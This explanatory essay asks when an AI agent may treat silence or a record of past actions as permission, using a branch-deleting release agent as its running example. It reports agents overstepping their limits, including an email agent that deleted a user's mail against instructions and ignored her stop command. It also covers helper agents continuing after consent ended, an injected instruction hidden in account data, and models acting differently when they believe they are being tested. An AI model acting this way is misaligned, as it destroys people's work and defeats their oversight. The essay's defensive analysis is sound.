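Anthropic re-examined users' Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model did the grading, so the approval prompts may not explain the whole difference. Still, these results don't suggest that asking for approval more often makes people safer.

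The other objection is that good human assistants learn from what people tolerate. An assistant who asked every Friday whether to water the office plants would be tiresome, and by the tenth week nobody would doubt that they had permission. Under agency law, too, an employer who knowingly tolerates what a clerk does can give the clerk real authority. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that AI agents could similarly learn what a user wants and ask only when they depart from it, but don't say how large a departure should trigger a question.

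Someone who accepts only express permission can fairly answer the complaint about fatigue by pointing out that the agent can ask once. After the first release it could have written, "May I delete branches after each release if their work is already in the main line? I'd leave the others alone." The lead could answer in a few seconds, and the answer would cover the next thirty-nine releases. It would also settle what happens to unmerged work, which forty silences leave unclear.

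The comparison with human assistants is fair for a task like watering plants, but a human assistant works slowly, usually in sight of other people, and can notice a frown. A human assistant who has learned that watering the plants is fine also doesn't conclude that shredding old files is fine, while agents make that kind of leap too often.

An agent can't request standing permission for each of the hundreds of small choices it makes in a session, such as what to call a temporary file or which test to run first. elliotmilco's rule would quickly run into this problem, because almost any line of code has a defensible alternative. It makes more sense to treat a request as permission for ordinary choices about how to carry it out, and to require separate permission only for something beyond the requested work.

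elliotmilco is right about one thing, though, in a rule that says "Reversibility confers no mandate". A small choice is permitted because it is part of the job. That the agent can undo it only limits the damage if the agent has misread the job. elliotmilco also had good reason to object to the paragraph's factual claim, since they were watching and could have answered. An agent that wrongly believes nobody is there will skip a question that would have cost almost nothing.

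### What a good record can earn

When an agent asks for standing permission, the principal has to decide how much to trust its record. An accident with an email agent shows that a good record can mislead. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her real inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. On the real one, which was much bigger, it started deleting messages. Her instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the agent condensed the mail to fit into the model's working memory.

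The agent behaved well in those weeks, but only on an inbox small enough for it to keep its instructions in view. The principal learns most from a trial that includes the conditions likely to cause trouble. A trial of the branch agent would include a few test branches with unmerged work, to see whether the agent leaves them alone.

The agent also has to behave the same way in the trial as it will later. Under the October 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or evaluation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. If a model is careful only when it thinks the consequences are real, or only when it thinks someone is testing it, its trial record is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

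An agent's record belongs to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools, whereas a human employee's belongs to a person who is still there next year. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent can pass an audit and then behave differently after an update or a change of tools, so a single certification isn't enough. If the team moved the branch agent to a new model after the thirtieth release, only the last ten of its forty clean-ups are evidence about the current agent.

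Silverlock's proposal is more cautious than the phrase "earned autonomy" suggests. A review proposes removing permissions that many successful tasks never used. It also proposes allowing blocked actions that repeatedly coincide with failed work, if the task's definition and the owner of the data or system support the change. The evidence therefore mostly concerns what the agent needs rather than how well it has behaved. Silverlock warns against relying on repetition because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action "until it looks routine". Removing permissions also requires human judgment, since an unused permission may be there for a rare recovery job.

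The branch agent would have a weak case for permission under this proposal, since no release has ever failed because a branch wasn't deleted. A lead could still grant the permission to keep things tidy, but that would be the lead's preference, and the forty deletions wouldn't show that the job required it.

Silverlock lets an agent lose permissions during a task but not gain them. In one example, a finance agent compares a payment company's report with two sets of accounts every night. At first it can also contact the payment company's support desk. Once the agent requests the confidential report, the software closes that channel before letting the agent read the report. Somebody has hidden an instruction in the accounts to attach the full account history to a support case, but the attempt fails because the channel is closed. The agent's past actions are therefore a reason to allow it less,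 the opposite of using old deletions to justify new ones.

How long a record of success an agent needs depends on the act. Checking that a branch's work is already in the main line removes most of the risk of deleting the branch, so the lead could reasonably permit such deletions after one release. For unmerged branches, even a long record would give little assurance, because the dangerous cases are rare and the loss may be permanent. Records are most useful for acts between these extremes, such as editing release notes, where mistakes happen but people can see and correct them.

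### Which legal safeguards suit an agent

Courts treat silence as permission only under certain conditions. Most of these conditions have a reasonable equivalent for AI agents, though some need to be stricter and one is reversed.

| Safeguard | What it does in law | What could do the same for an agent | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Stops people from losing out over acts they don't know about | A reply or decision showing that the principal read about this kind of act | Yes, but "should have known" isn't enough |
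| Openness | Denies any benefit to someone who hides what they do | A plain notice of the act, plus a log that other software keeps | Yes, but the agent's own report isn't enough |
| Duration | Gives an owner time to notice, and eventually ends old disputes | A waiting period before the act, and an end date for each permission | Not as a source of permission |
| Chance to object | Makes silence a choice | Notice before the act, a named person to answer and an easy way to refuse | Yes, but a missed deadline should normally mean no |
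| Sameness of act | Keeps tolerance of one thing from covering another | A comparison of targets, contents and effects, not just commands | Yes, though software does it badly |
| No standing objection | Lets one clear protest continue to count | A saved refusal that software checks before every act | Yes, easily |
| Revocability | Lets a principal end an agent's authority by giving notice | A stop control outside the model that also reaches any helper agents | Yes |

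The test for what the principal knew has to be stricter than "should have known", because that rule protects outsiders, while an agent deciding whether to act can ask the principal. For openness, Silverlock recommends a log that doesn't depend on the model's account, since hostile text that changes what a model does can also change what it reports.

An agent's permission becomes more doubtful over time, because people leave, projects change and old branches acquire new contents. A permission that nobody has looked at for a year should probably lapse. Time also gives people a chance to respond, so the number of separate times the principal looked matters, regardless of how many acts took place in between.

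Silence should count as permission only when someone with authority over the work has said so in advance and people have had a chance to object. A lead could write: "List the merged branches two working days before each release, and delete them unless somebody objects." If nobody objects in that time, the agent may delete the branches. Its authority comes from the lead's rule, whereas Felthouse failed to buy his nephew's horse because he alone had decided what silence would mean. Such a rule best suits acts that do little harm if someone misses the message, for example while on holiday.

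Telling a human agent to stop is normally enough to revoke permission, but AI agents need additional safeguards. Yue told OpenClaw to stop from her phone, but it kept deleting until she ran to the computer. When asked later, it said it remembered her instruction and had violated it. Jenkins and colleagues add that when one agent hands work to another, the second may continue as though the user's consent were still in force. OpenAI's 2025 text addressed this by requiring every helper agent to keep to the same scope and obey the same requests to stop.

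### A decision procedure

The following procedure is this reference's own synthesis, and no court or company has adopted it. It applies when an agent is considering doing something it has done before.

1. Look for an objection or restriction that is still in force. If there is one, don't act, however old it is.
2. Look for an express instruction or standing permission from someone entitled to give it. If it covers this act, on this target in its present state, go ahead.
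3. If an instruction exists but its wording leaves the act unclear, use history to interpret it only when the act is part of the requested work, the agent can fully undo it, and it puts nobody else's work at risk. Tell the principal afterwards.
4. Otherwise, leave the act undone and ask. Treat no answer as no, unless the principal has expressly agreed beforehand that silence will mean yes.
5. If the same question keeps coming up, ask for a standing permission that states what it covers, what it leaves out and when it ends.

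At step 3, an agent can use earlier silence as evidence of what an instruction means. At step 5, an established habit is a reason to ask for permission. Neither silence nor a lack of harm can replace the express permission in step 2.

### The forty-first release

Suppose first that the agent has never reported its deletions. Nobody has had a chance to object, so the forty times nobody did are not evidence of permission. No instruction mentions branches either, so the agent should stop deleting them. It should also give the team a list of everything it has removed, because some colleagues may still have copies on their own machines and can check whether anything is missing.

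Now suppose the agent lists its deletions in a summary, the lead has clearly read it, and every deleted branch held only merged work. A human clerk with this history might well have implied authority to carry on. The procedure is stricter, because the lead has never given an instruction that the history could help interpret. Even after forty releases, the agent should leave the branches alone this time and ask for standing permission in the same summary. The lead can grant it with one word, and the next person who runs the agent will have a written rule.

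If the lead had instead written "prepare the release and tidy up afterwards", the agent could delete the merged branches and report it, provided it first recorded each branch's last commit so that it could recreate the branch. "Tidy up" is ambiguous, but forty summaries that the lead read without complaint are good evidence that it includes merged branches. Auto mode would probably still block a batch deletion on wording that vague, so a team that uses it should expect to write the rule down.

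In the last version, the agent reports its deletions and the lead reads the reports, but one branch now holds a colleague's unmerged work. The agent shouldn't delete that branch. The earlier reports concerned merged branches, so the lead's silence about them isn't permission to delete this one, even combined with the instruction to tidy up. A standing permission to delete "stale branches" wouldn't be enough either if the lead gave it with clutter in mind, because this branch fits the wording but holds unmerged work.

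The agent should ask the colleague about the branch instead. OpenAI's 2025 text recommended making a backup before any irreversible step. A backup would make a mistake here much less serious, but the agent still wouldn't have permission. If the colleague never answers, the branch stays and the team has one extra name in its list of branches.

### Where the procedure could fail

Step 3 relies on the agent to judge what is part of the job and what it can undo, and agents aren't very good at judging their own limits. SmarterArticles reports on an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of cases. An agent that makes this mistake may also treat the only copy of a colleague's work as clutter. Other software should therefore check the facts where it can, such as whether a branch's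 work is already in the main branch.

The agent could also lose the procedure itself, as OpenClaw seems to have lost Yue's instruction. Objections and permissions should therefore be stored outside the model's working memory, in files that software checks before each action.

Steps that are harmless individually can have a serious effect together. An agent might rename five hundred files one at a time, each change easy to reverse, and leave a project nobody can navigate. The agent has to apply step 3 to the whole series, even though it may not know at the start how long the series will be.

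Asking for one standing permission instead of forty single ones also means that if the lead clicks yes without reading, the mistake repeats at every release until the permission ends. The agent would do better to ask for the standing permission when it presents a plan, since users reject plans far more often than they refuse single commands.

Shared agents are harder still. Silverlock describes an agent that works for both Alice and Bob, where only Alice may see the revenue figures, and is not comfortable saying that anyone can build proper controls for this today. For the branches, step 2 requires permission from someone entitled to give it, but a team may never have decided whether the lead can permit the deletion of other people's work. Jenkins and colleagues raise the same difficulty about bystanders, who have never dealt with the agent but can be affected by its actions.

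Waiting for an answer can also do harm. If the server's disk fills up at three in the morning and only deleting old files would keep it running, an agent following step 4 will wait while the service goes down. Teams that can't accept this should decide in advance what the agent may delete in an emergency. They should also limit how often the agent asks questions, because people who tire of them tend to switch the checks off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.
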